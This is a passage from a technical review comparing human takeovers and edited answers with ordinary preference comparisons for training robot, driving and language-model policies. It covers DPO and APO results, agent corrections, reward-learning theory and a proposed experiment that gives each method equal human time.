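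SiLRI and HIL-SERL never succeeded at the snack or bowl tasks in this study, and a person was in control at least 90 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about how best to use corrections, because both methods trained their policies from scratch, while BEE's frozen policy had already learned from at least 200 demonstrations per task. The comparison with DAgger is fairer because BEE and DAgger started from the same pretrained policy. DAgger cloned the corrections, which lowered success on the charger task from 90.0 to 63.3 percent. Cloning had also failed to improve the base policy in HAPO's tests.

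An operator can also be consistently wrong. If an operator always pushes the charger in at a slightly wrong angle, BEE will hold the policy close to that angle. Zhao and colleagues add that the estimates are less reliable where corrections are sparse, and they leave training with several operators to future work. If two operators were each consistent but preferred different angles, their combined corrections would look like those of one inconsistent person, and BEE would loosen the limit on that dimension even though both operators were precise.

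## Corrected text as the preferred answer in language models

When a person edits a language model's answer, the edited version is the preferred response in a preference pair and the original is the rejected one. As in a robot takeover, the policy produced only the rejected response.

### An edited answer as a training pair

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues used a second language model as the editor. In the example below, taken from their paper, the prompt contained a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asked how relevant the example of a restaurant in Paris was to the table.

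| | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| Original (rejected) | counts 2 Parisian restaurants out of 5; rates the example highly relevant; ends by asking for the user's own rating |
| Revision (preferred) | counts 3 out of 5 and adds that this is 60 percent; gives the same rating; ends by praising Paris as a "culinary capital" |

In the DPO loss, the prompt is x, the revision is y⁺ and the original is y⁻. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

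log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Any opening words that the original and corrected versions share cancel in the log-ratio gap. Identical words after the first difference don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text.

Suppose an edit changed only the digit, from 2 to 3, and left the probability of everything else the same. The reference policy writes "2" with probability 0.6 and "3" with probability 0.3. If training changes these to 0.2 and 0.7, the model usually counts correctly, but the gap is only

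log(0.7/0.3) − log(0.2/0.6) = 1.9

At β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60 and the weight on the pair from 0.050 to 0.045. DPO therefore keeps training the model on this one digit long after the model has learned the correction.

The restaurant pair also shows that an edit can change style along with substance. The edit corrects the count and adds praise for Paris that only changes the style, and one label covers both changes. If editors correct a different fact in each answer but always add the same kind of flourish, the flourish is the more consistent difference, and the policy may learn it more readily than the facts.

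### Edits made by people

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used human edits to train its Llama 3 models. Annotators compared two responses from different models and could then improve the better one by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked in the order edited, chosen, rejected. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings along with ordinary pairs.

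Meta also changed the DPO loss in two ways that matter for pairs that share a lot of text. It left out formatting tokens, because the loss would try to raise and lower the probability of a token that appears in both responses at the same time. It also added a supervised term, weighted at 0.2, partly to keep the preferred response from losing probability.

Meta used a procedure closer to a takeover to teach the models to use tools such as a search engine. Annotators chose between two messages at each point in a dialogue. If both had major problems, the annotator edited one, and the dialogue continued from the edited message. The finished models also learned from many other kinds of data, so their scores don't show how much the edits contributed.

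In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released a dataset with 14,461 responses that people had edited using feedback written by other annotators. Editing changed the average length of an answer by less than 100 characters in general, scientific and multilingual tasks, but increased it from 2,244 to 3,026 characters in coding. Wang and colleagues think the editors were adding comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. A policy trained to prefer these edits could learn to write longer code whether or not the extra text is useful.

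The edited version isn't always better. Early in the project, editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. The researchers used the data to train models that criticise and edit answers, not to update the policy that wrote them. A model trained to imitate the edits often just copied the original, probably because most of the words in an edited answer are unchanged.

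A reward learned from edits may also work best on the kind of writing the editors saw. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a reward model for writing quality whose choices agreed with experts most often on fiction, which made up most of its training data.

### Revised pairs against judged pairs

In a 2024 study, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the closest controlled comparison of corrected and judged answers. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), GPT-4-turbo revised the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained. Because no person edited the answers, the study is only indirect evidence about human corrections.

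The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **Revised (CLAIR):** Llama's answer is rejected, and GPT-4-turbo's minimal revision of it is preferred.
- **Judged, own answers:** Llama writes two answers and GPT-4-turbo picks the better one.
- **Judged, others' answers:** both answers and the judgment come from UltraFeedback. About 80 percent of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
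- **Stronger model:** Llama's answer is rejected, and an answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch is preferred.

They trained on each dataset with five losses. DPO and supervised training on the preferred answers were two of them, and a third was a version of KTO for pairs. The other two were new and belong to a family called Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). Let r(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which is positive if a response has become more likely since training began. The new losses are

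APO-zero = −logistic(r(y⁺)) + logistic(r(y⁻))

APO-down = logistic(r(y⁺)) − logistic(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more, which makes sense when the policy already writes better answers than the preferred ones in the data. DPO controls only the gap between the two likelihoods.

The table shows the gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41 percent before this training. Each cell gives the best of 18 checkpoints on the June 2024 questions, then on the August 2024 questions.

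| Loss | Revised (CLAIR) | Judged, own answers | Judged, others' answers | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| KTO for pairs | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
| Supervised | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| APO-zero | **7.65** / **5.95** | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
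| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

The June figures for supervised training need some caution, because one dataset's published average over the checkpoints is higher than its published maximum.

Revised pairs with APO-zero gave the best result on both the June and August question sets, and the June gain closed 45 percent of the gap with GPT-4-turbo. But the lead over the best result from judged pairs was 3.0 points in June and only 0.6 in August. Picking each method's best checkpoint on the test itself also inflates its score. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, the lead was 1.3 points in June and 0.9 in August.

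The advantage also depended on the loss. With ordinary DPO, training on Llama's own judged answers improved scores more than training on the revisions, by 4.00 points compared with 0.55 in June and 5.20 compared with 5.05 in August. On AlpacaEval 2, with the best loss for each dataset, judged pairs raised the length-corrected win rate by 7.6 points and revised pairs by 5.1. Revised pairs also lengthened the model's answers more under DPO, by 966 characters compared with 341 for judged pairs.

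The study's most informative comparison is with the stronger model's answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred text in both datasets, but with APO-zero, training on the revisions raised Llama's score by 7.65 points in June, while training on the fresh answers lowered it by 1.70. Revisions shared an average of 43 percent of their distinct tokens with the original, and fresh answers 24 percent. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that a contrastive loss responds to any difference between two answers, so it helps if most of the differences are improvements. In both datasets, the preferred answers started out unlikely for Llama and the rejected ones likely, which counts against the explanation that the fresh answers did worse because they were too unlike anything Llama would write.

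Similarity to the original can't be the only explanation, though, because Llama's own judged answers shared 39 percent of their tokens, almost as many as the revisions. A revision may also contain a fact or an argument found in neither of the model's own attempts, whereas a judge can only choose between them.

### Later tests

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) had annotators mark passages they liked or disliked and give reasons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then rewrote its own answers accordingly, so people decided what to correct but still didn't write the corrections. The researchers trained the model on several kinds of pairs and had four people judge the results. A 169-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons.

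| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each edit against the version before it | 1,303 | 1634 |

Marking passages took little extra time because most of the work was reading. Annotators spent 455 seconds on two answers with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one. Corrected pairs therefore outperformed ordinary pairs per minute of human time as well as per pair, at least for long answers.

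The evidence is still thin. The human scores are based on 263 judgments, and the 95 percent interval for the stepwise edits' lead over ordinary comparisons runs from 4 to 247 points. The models in the last three rows were also first trained on the full rewrites with supervised learning, though that training alone had no benefit. When the researchers cut the stepwise edits to 277 pairs, the score was still 1620, so the larger number of pairs explains little of the lead.

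As in the CLAIR study, the choice of loss affected the results. CH-Wang and colleagues chose the loss separately for each kind of data, and DPO performed best only on ordinary comparisons. On stepwise edits, DPO could make the model degenerate completely. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, since the two texts in each pair differ by only a few words.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, examine when user edits fit the Bradley-Terry model. An edit pair arises when the model writes A and the user turns it into B, or when the model writes B and the user turns it into A. The probability that B is preferred is the share of these pairs in which the user turned A into B. If the model writes A and B equally often, and users turn A into B three times as often as B into A, this probability is 75 percent. Misra and colleagues prove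 that the Bradley-Terry model holds if the ratio of the A-to-B editing rate to the B-to-A rate equals the ratio of the probabilities that the best policy gives to B and A.

They tested this with a language model as the user. It had hidden style preferences and edited summaries and emails to match them. A thorough user applied every preference, while a partial user applied only a few at random. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained model's answers, as a fraction of their length, so lower is better.

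| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Cloning the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus cloning | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Cloning barely helped with summaries when the training edits were partial, since a partly edited answer is still a poor one to copy. DPO beat cloning in three of the four settings, but with thorough edits of summaries it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or with cloning, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output. Adding a cloning term to DPO gave by far the best summaries but didn't improve on DPO alone for emails. The summary result resembles what Cai and colleagues found with simulated cars.

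### Stepping in while an agent works

A language model can also act as an *agent* that carries out a task over many steps, such as fixing a program or ordering something online. Users often step in. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), users edited the code in 59.0 percent of the sessions in a collection of real coding work.

These corrections don't always mean the agent did something wrong. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people also step in because they left something out of the instructions. For example, some participants specified a brand of toothpaste only after seeing the agent choose a different one. Training a shared policy on such a correction would teach it one customer's taste. *TellOnce* (2026) describes an alternative that turns a user's correction into a written rule for later tasks without changing the model's parameters.

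*UI-TARS* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of training on corrected steps. Its agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Annotators reviewed recordings of the agent's runs, found the step where it went wrong and supplied the right action. DPO then trained the agent on pairs of actions with the same instruction and history, using the corrected action as preferred and the agent's original action as rejected. The table shows success rates on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, with at most 15 steps per task.

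| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| 72 billion parameters | 18.8% | 22.7% |

Each rate is an average of three runs. If all 1,107 attempts are treated as independent, the 95 percent margin of error for a difference between rates is about 3.4 points, so the larger model's gain is probably real and the smaller model's could be chance. Both models had already learned from corrected steps through supervised training, so the gain suggests that the rejected actions provide additional useful information. The experiments included no comparison with pairs in which people only chose between two of the agent's own actions.

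*GUITAR* (2026) compares the two versions of the smaller model on three tasks and finds that DPO moved some of the errors to other steps. The DPO version had its own weak points, such as a search screen where it often typed the wrong location.

A later version of the agent, UI-TARS-2, used live corrections. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how annotators watched the agent work and either accepted a proposed action or replaced it. The developers used these data for supervised training instead of DPO. UI-TARS-2 reached 47.5 percent on OSWorld, but it also had a different base model and extensive reinforcement learning, so the score is weak evidence of how much the corrections helped.

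Another model can take over instead of a person. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) switches a coding agent to a stronger model at a random point in its run. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a teacher model supplies the right action at every turn, whichever model is acting. A random switch doesn't imply that the learner had made a mistake, so it is a poor source of preference labels.

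If all corrections change the model's answer in the same direction, they can teach it a crude rule. *EAVer* (2026) describes a system that checks factual claims and learns from 794 pairs with identical context. In 405 of them, the correction changes "supported" to "unsupported", and in the other 389 it does the reverse. If all the pairs were of the first kind, the model could satisfy them by rejecting every doubtful claim.

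### Returning to the point of the mistake

A conversation can restart from any message, whereas a robot can't return to exactly the state it was in before a mistake. An agent's task can also restart from an earlier point if the agent works on a virtual machine that engineers can restore. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a coding tool in which users branch off from an earlier point in the agent's run, and the system compares the two branches to infer what the user wanted.

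This makes it possible to test whether a correction helped. Engineers can restart the agent many times from the original action and from the corrected one, then compare how often it finishes the task. The comparison needs a large sample. If the agent succeeds 40 percent of the time from the original action and 70 percent from the corrected one, the 95 percent margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 42 points with ten runs of each and 13 points with a hundred.

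The *UI-TARS* annotators corrected the agent's mistakes in two ways. If the agent closed a web page it should have bookmarked, they first supplied the right action for that step, clicking the bookmark button. They then let the mistake stand and supplied the right action for the next step, reopening the page. The agent could learn both to avoid the error and to recover from it, whereas a late human takeover of a robot mainly teaches recovery.

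Some actions on a computer, such as sending an email or paying for an order, are irreversible. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* found that people sometimes stop an agent early to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo. The rejected action is then never carried out, so its consequences can be observed only in a simulated copy of the website.

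## Whether takeover pairs teach more than ordinary comparisons

A takeover pair differs from an ordinary comparison in three ways. It comes from a moment when a person thought the policy was going wrong, the person supplies the preferred behaviour, and both behaviours start from the same state. Each feature can occur without the others. For example, a person can choose between two of the policy's attempts at a difficult corner, or demonstrate a better path through an easy one. Most relevant experiments test only one or two of these features.

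### Where the pair comes from

Suppose a computer cuts recordings of a learning car into clips of 1.5 seconds, and 5 percent of the clips touch a hazard such as a parked van. If it draws two clips at random, the chance that exactly one of them touches a hazard is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

or 9.5 percent. A person therefore has to answer about 10.5 random comparisons, on average, to get one that concerns the hazard. Every takeover prompted by a hazard concerns it.

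This advantage is large per label, but most of it disappears per minute of human time. At four seconds an answer, 10.5 comparisons take 42 seconds. Someone watching the car live sees a hazard in one of every 20 clips, and 20 clips take 30 seconds to watch. If only 0.5 percent of clips touch a hazard, the times rise to about 6.7 minutes for comparisons and 5 minutes for watching, so the ratio hardly changes.

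Choosing which clips to compare can make ordinary comparisons teach more than takeover pairs. If the computer can detect contact with a hazard, it can always show one clip with contact and one without, and each answer then takes four seconds. But these pairs have low Fisher information because the answer is obvious. Recording the clip with contact also requires the car to touch the hazard, so this method is acceptable only in a simulator.

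### Who supplies the better behaviour

When a person compares two of the policy's attempts, they can't prefer anything better than what the policy did. If the policy gets round the van properly 2 percent of the time, only 3.9 percent of pairs contain one good attempt and one bad one. In nearly all the others, the person is choosing between two failures. A competent driver who takes over supplies a good attempt every time. This advantage shrinks as the policy improves, because a policy that succeeds half the time produces a good and a bad attempt in half of its pairs.

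The correction a person supplies also carries different information than the timing of the takeover. Wang and Fitzgerald trained separate models on the robot's behaviour before people stepped in and on the corrections that followed. Models trained on pairs that compared each point of the correction with the matching point of the robot's plan were best at identifying the goal people had in mind. Models trained on pairs from before the takeover were better at predicting when people would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. The study did not train a policy or include ordinary comparisons, so it shows that the two sources complement each other but not how much either would teach a robot.

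As training data, though, a person's behaviour is limited by their skill, and it may differ from the policy's in ways unrelated to the mistake. Results for text from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a policy learns most from a supplied behaviour that fixes the problem and changes little else.

### Starting from the same state

Two clips from different drives differ in road and traffic as well as in driving. Suppose the better manoeuvre raises a clip's score by 1 point, while differences in the starting situation make clip scores vary with a standard deviation of 2. The clip with the better manoeuvre then has the higher score only 64 percent of the time, even if nobody misjudges a clip. Starting both clips from the same state removes this noise.

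The benefit of a shared starting state depends on how people judge. If they compare regret instead of summed reward, they already allow for a difficult start, so sharing one adds less. Ordinary comparisons can also share a start. A simulator can return to a saved state and run the policy again, and language models normally produce both responses from the same prompt. Takeover pairs have the greatest advantage with real robots, which can't return to exactly the same state.

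### What nobody takes over for

Takeovers reveal little about states where the system does well. People would rarely take the wheel because a ride was slightly jerky, but they could easily say which of two uneventful clips was smoother. They can also rank any two behaviours the policy produces, including ones no person could perform, such as a one-legged robot's backflip.

Takeovers also become scarce as training succeeds. A supervisor who steps in every ten seconds produces 360 takeovers an hour, and one who steps in every ten minutes produces six. Someone who compares clips can still answer 900 questions an hour. The few remaining takeovers may be valuable because they concern mistakes that earlier training did not fix, but they provide almost no information about the rest of the drive.

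### One model for every kind of feedback

To weigh these advantages against each other, researchers need a common measure of what different kinds of feedback teach. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* provides the basis for one by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A *grounding function*, ψ, turns each option c into the behaviour it would lead to. The probability of choosing c is then

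P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers all the options and β is the person's rationality coefficient.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | two recorded trajectories | the trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have produced | the trajectory itself |
| Improvement | the robot's trajectory and the person's version | the trajectory itself |
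| Stop | switch the robot off or do nothing | stay in place or carry on |

A takeover fits two of these rows, improvement and demonstration. Treated as an improvement, it compares two options, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Treated as a demonstration, it implies that the person's action was better than every alternative. With nine possible actions, a demonstration gives eight comparisons instead of one, but seven of them may be wrong if the person only grabbed the wheel to avoid a crash.

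A person's choice of one kind of feedback over another can also be informative. The same paper simulates a grid in which a person could either correct a robot or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so a sensible person switched the robot off. A robot that took this choice into account learned more about the danger than one that considered only the stop itself. But if the simulated person chose between the two at random, taking the choice into account made the robot's inferences worse. Similarly, a driver who brakes behind the van instead of steering round it may have seen that the other lane was blocked, or may have panicked.

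### How much each kind of feedback rules out

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this model to measure how far feedback narrows down the possible rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake. Preferring trajectory A to trajectory B then rules out every set of weights w for which

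w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) < 0

where Φ is the discounted sum of a trajectory's features. Feedback has taught more if fewer weights remain possible.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out at least as many possibilities about what the person prefers as corrections or stops do, because a comparison can set any trajectory against any other. A correction only sets a trajectory against another from the same starting state, and a stop only sets a trajectory against its own beginning followed by standing still. Any ranking that corrections or stops provide could therefore come from a comparison. Comparisons rule out more only if they add a ranking that doesn't follow from the rest. They can add one to what corrections provide only if there are at least two starting states.

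The extra rankings across starting states may not improve the policy in the environment where people gave them. If that environment is deterministic, the best policy depends only on how trajectories from the same state rank, and unlimited corrections already determine that ranking, apart from ties. The extra rankings matter more when the learned reward has to work in a different environment.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback of any kind from one environment can leave the reward uncertain. If a training car can drive at only one speed, for example, neither comparisons nor takeovers can show what speed people want. The researchers computed which rewards remained possible for 200 small grid layouts and found that some layouts left far more than others.

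The researchers drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in a small grid with two features, and repeated this 100 times for each number. For every number, demonstrations left the fewest rewards still possible, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at around 15 pieces, while corrections and stops levelled off much earlier. This counts against takeover pairs, since comparisons narrowed down the reward more than corrections did, even with little feedback.

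More labels can stop narrowing down the reward if the compared trajectories always differ in similar ways. Suppose the reward has two features and a known overall scale, so that each possible reward is a direction on a circle. If the differences between the compared trajectories are spread evenly over the directions the true reward favours, then after n comparisons an average of 1/(n + 1) of the circle still fits the labels, or 5 percent after 20. If all the differences lie within 30 degrees of the true reward, an average of 35 percent still fits after 20 labels, and no number of labels can reduce this below a third. Corrections from a few similar states can have this problem. Takeovers would be more varied if the car drove on many kinds of road and made many kinds of mistake.

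### When stops beat comparisons

The order changed in grids containing lava, where stops led to better behaviour than comparisons when Larian and colleagues sampled feedback uniformly. They trained on 40 layouts and tested the learned rewards on 10 others. The true reward gave entering lava a weight of −8, being next to it −2, distance from the goal −1 and each step −0.05.

Stops clustered where the robot was about to enter the lava, whereas two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. The example in which 5 percent of clips touch a hazard shows the same effect. A stop doesn't show the robot a better route, so the advantage must come largely from where people give the feedback.

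The advantage disappeared when an algorithm picked first the layouts and then the pieces of feedback that added the most new constraints. In one set of 50 lava grids, the learned policies lost no return with comparisons, corrections or demonstrations, and 0.188 on average with stops. Stops also required 12.0 layouts on average, compared with 7.5 for comparisons and 6.9 for corrections. But the algorithm chose feedback for a teacher who already knew the true reward, so a real system couldn't choose its questions as well.

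The assumption of an error-free teacher matters even more. If each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 answers are all right is only 12 percent, and a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a wrong answer makes the true reward less likely but doesn't rule it out.

People can also disagree with the designer's reward without being careless. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots. The screen displayed both returns, but in some comparisons most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. People make errors in takeovers too, such as stepping in late or unnecessarily. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous tasks such as driving to future work.

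### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested larger tasks with neural-network reward models. Their ten environments comprised six simulated bodies learning to walk, run or swim, a robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They simulated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
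- demonstrations
- corrections
- *descriptions*, which give a score to a typical combination of state and action
- comparisons of two descriptions

Each kind of feedback had a dataset of 10,000 examples, with clips of up to 50 steps. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then a policy on each reward model, and repeated this with five datasets. Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons in every environment. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Corrections were not consistently better.

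Corrections and demonstrations produced rewards that correlated less with the true reward than those from other kinds of feedback. Metz and colleagues say this is because corrections depend on an expert policy's behaviour, while comparisons come directly from the true reward. However, the correlation was a poor guide to how well the trained policy performed. In the simulated humanoid task, policies came close to the expert's performance even when the learned reward correlated weakly with the true one.

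Unlike takeovers, these corrections didn't concentrate on mistakes, because they started at random points. To make one, the researchers returned the simulator to the start of a recorded clip, let an expert policy act from there, and kept the expert's version if it had a higher return. The experiment suggests that showing a better behaviour from the same start doesn't guarantee an advantage over ordinary comparisons, even with equal numbers of labels. With equal human time, corrections would probably look worse, since producing 50 steps of skilled movement takes longer than choosing between two clips.

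Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise stopped the reward model from concentrating on nearly identical pairs. Corrections made at random points may include many such pairs, because the original behaviour was often already good.

### When the person makes mistakes

In the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, demonstrations provided more information than comparisons when people were highly rational but less when they made many mistakes, even though the rationality coefficient was the same for both types of feedback.

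For example, suppose a person cares about one of four goals, and the system assigns all four equal probability. Under each goal, a different one of the 20 possible manoeuvres earns 1 point and the other 19 earn nothing. In a demonstration, the person chooses from all 20 manoeuvres, while in a comparison they choose between two of the four that serve a goal.

| Rationality coefficient β | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
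|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 1, a demonstrator usually picks one of the 16 manoeuvres that reveal nothing about the goal, while a well-chosen comparison leaves those manoeuvres out. At β = 5, the demonstrator usually picks the right manoeuvre, which identifies one of the four goals.

People may also make more errors in one kind of feedback than in another. In a study from the same paper, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, and people were nearly perfect only on the comparisons. A takeover resembles the demonstrations in this respect, because the person must act quickly from an awkward position. However, neither the study nor the simulations accounted for the time each kind of feedback took.

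The best type of feedback may also change during training. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* tested a system that could request either demonstrations or comparisons in 25-by-25 grids, with error-free answers. Demonstrations were better while the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. If takeovers behave like demonstrations, an experiment that stops early will favour them.

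### The closest experiment so far

Zhu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. All their methods trained on the same human driving and takeovers in a simulated road environment. Most also learned a *cost function*, which estimates how bad an action is in a given state. The basic version learned the cost by adding noise to the expert's actions and treating larger deviations as worse. Two other versions added preference pairs:

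- **Ordinary comparisons:** people compared two stretches of the policy's driving. The researchers chose stretches where five cloned policies disagreed most about what to do.
- **Takeover timing:** a stretch that ended in a takeover counted as worse than one that didn't, provided that the supervisor had been at least as tolerant during the first.

| Result | No preference pairs | Ordinary comparisons | Takeover timing |
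|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance driven | 381 | 513 | 928 |
| Highway, drives that failed | 84% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout, drives completed | 56% | 65% | 72% |
| Roundabout, drives that failed | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Intersection, drives completed | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Intersection, drives that failed | 45% | 46% | 40% |

A drive failed if the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Takeover timing had a very large advantage on the highway and a modest one at the roundabout, while at the intersection its only advantage was in safety. With a simulated humanoid and 150 takeovers by a programmed expert, takeover timing scored 3,863 and comparisons scored 3,739, with standard deviations above 300.

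In the pairs based on takeover timing, both sides show the policy's driving, and the two sides can start from different states, so these are not takeover pairs in the usual sense. The test therefore mainly measures how much it helps to know when people stepped in. On the highway, that information alone helped a great deal.

To match the number of takeovers, the researchers had people answer 2,200, 800 and 1,000 comparisons in the three road tasks. But each stretch before a takeover can be paired with many uneventful stretches, so takeovers yield many more pairs from the same number of human judgments. People also rated how late each takeover was on a scale from 1 to 4. When the researchers replaced these ratings with rough guesses, the distance covered on the highway fell to 706 units. The takeover method also used unsupervised drives, with failures labelled automatically. Without them, it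 still covered 833 units, and 50 percent of its drives failed.

Both versions used the takeovers, but the one with comparisons required more human time. At four seconds each, 2,200 comparisons would add about 2.4 hours. For a developer who has already collected takeovers, the result suggests using their timing before collecting comparisons. It doesn't show what would have happened if people had spent all their time on comparisons from the start.

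### An experiment with equal human time

No published experiment appears to have trained one policy on takeover pairs and another on ordinary comparisons with the same amount of human time. The ablations of PPL, PHIL and OHP-RL compare different ways of using takeovers. For text, CH-Wang and colleagues measured annotation time and found an advantage for corrected answers, but a language model wrote the corrections.

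A simulated car would be a good place to run the missing experiment, because the simulator can return to any state. Four versions could add the features of a takeover one at a time:

| Version | Where the pair comes from | Who produces the preferred clip | Same starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed comparisons | anywhere in a drive | the policy | no |
| Same-start comparisons | anywhere in a drive | the policy | yes |
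| Comparisons at trouble spots | where a supervisor objects | the policy | yes |
| Takeovers | where a supervisor objects | the person | yes |

In the third version, the supervisor watches the car live and presses a button when they would have taken over. The policy then drives twice from that state in the simulator, and the supervisor picks the better clip. In the fourth, the supervisor drives, and the simulator shows what the policy would have done from the same state. All clips would last one second, so that differences in length don't affect the result.

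Each policy would get 30 minutes of a person's time, including watching, waiting and switching control. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that its system took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and that several users complained about the wait. With that delay and four seconds to answer, a person could answer 37 comparisons in half an hour, compared with 450 if the questions were ready in advance. The researchers should therefore prepare questions in the background.

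The comparisons should also be well chosen. *CRED* (2026) designs questions for learning a robot's reward, and people in its user study found them easier to judge and less mentally demanding. Random selection has sometimes worked as well as active selection for language models, so a pilot study should decide which to use. The main study should train on each dataset with both a direct update and a reward model, then keep whichever does better on a separate set of roads. Otherwise the result could depend on a loss that happens to suit one kind of pair, as it did with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revised answers.

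The experiment also needs to control the amount of practice. At ten steps a second, 30 minutes of live driving gives 18,000 steps. One half of the experiment could limit every policy to that number, as if it were practicing on a real street. The other half could allow unlimited practice in the simulator, where training from comparisons might do much better.

The main measure would be the share of unfamiliar routes that each policy completes without help or a collision. Half the routes should contain hazards and half should be uneventful, because takeovers may teach a policy to handle hazards but little about uneventful driving. People who didn't train the policies could also judge the comfort of complete drives without knowing which policy they were watching. Testing after 5, 10, 20 and 30 minutes would show whether comparisons catch up with takeovers. The participants should include ordinary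 drivers as well as experts, since Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best action.

If success rates vary between policies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the number needed in each version to detect a 10-point difference is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 10² ≈ 16

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Sixteen people could each train one policy with every version, in random order, which would take a total of 32 hours in each half of the experiment.

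Takeover pairs would have a clear advantage if they beat mixed comparisons by at least 10 points and the 95 percent interval excluded zero. If comparisons at trouble spots did as well as takeover pairs, the advantage would come from where people gave the feedback, and they could press a button to mark those spots instead of steering. The person's driving would matter most if only the takeover version did well. With 16 policies in each version, the interval would extend about 7 points either way, so a measured difference of less than 3 points would rule out a 10-point advantage for either side.
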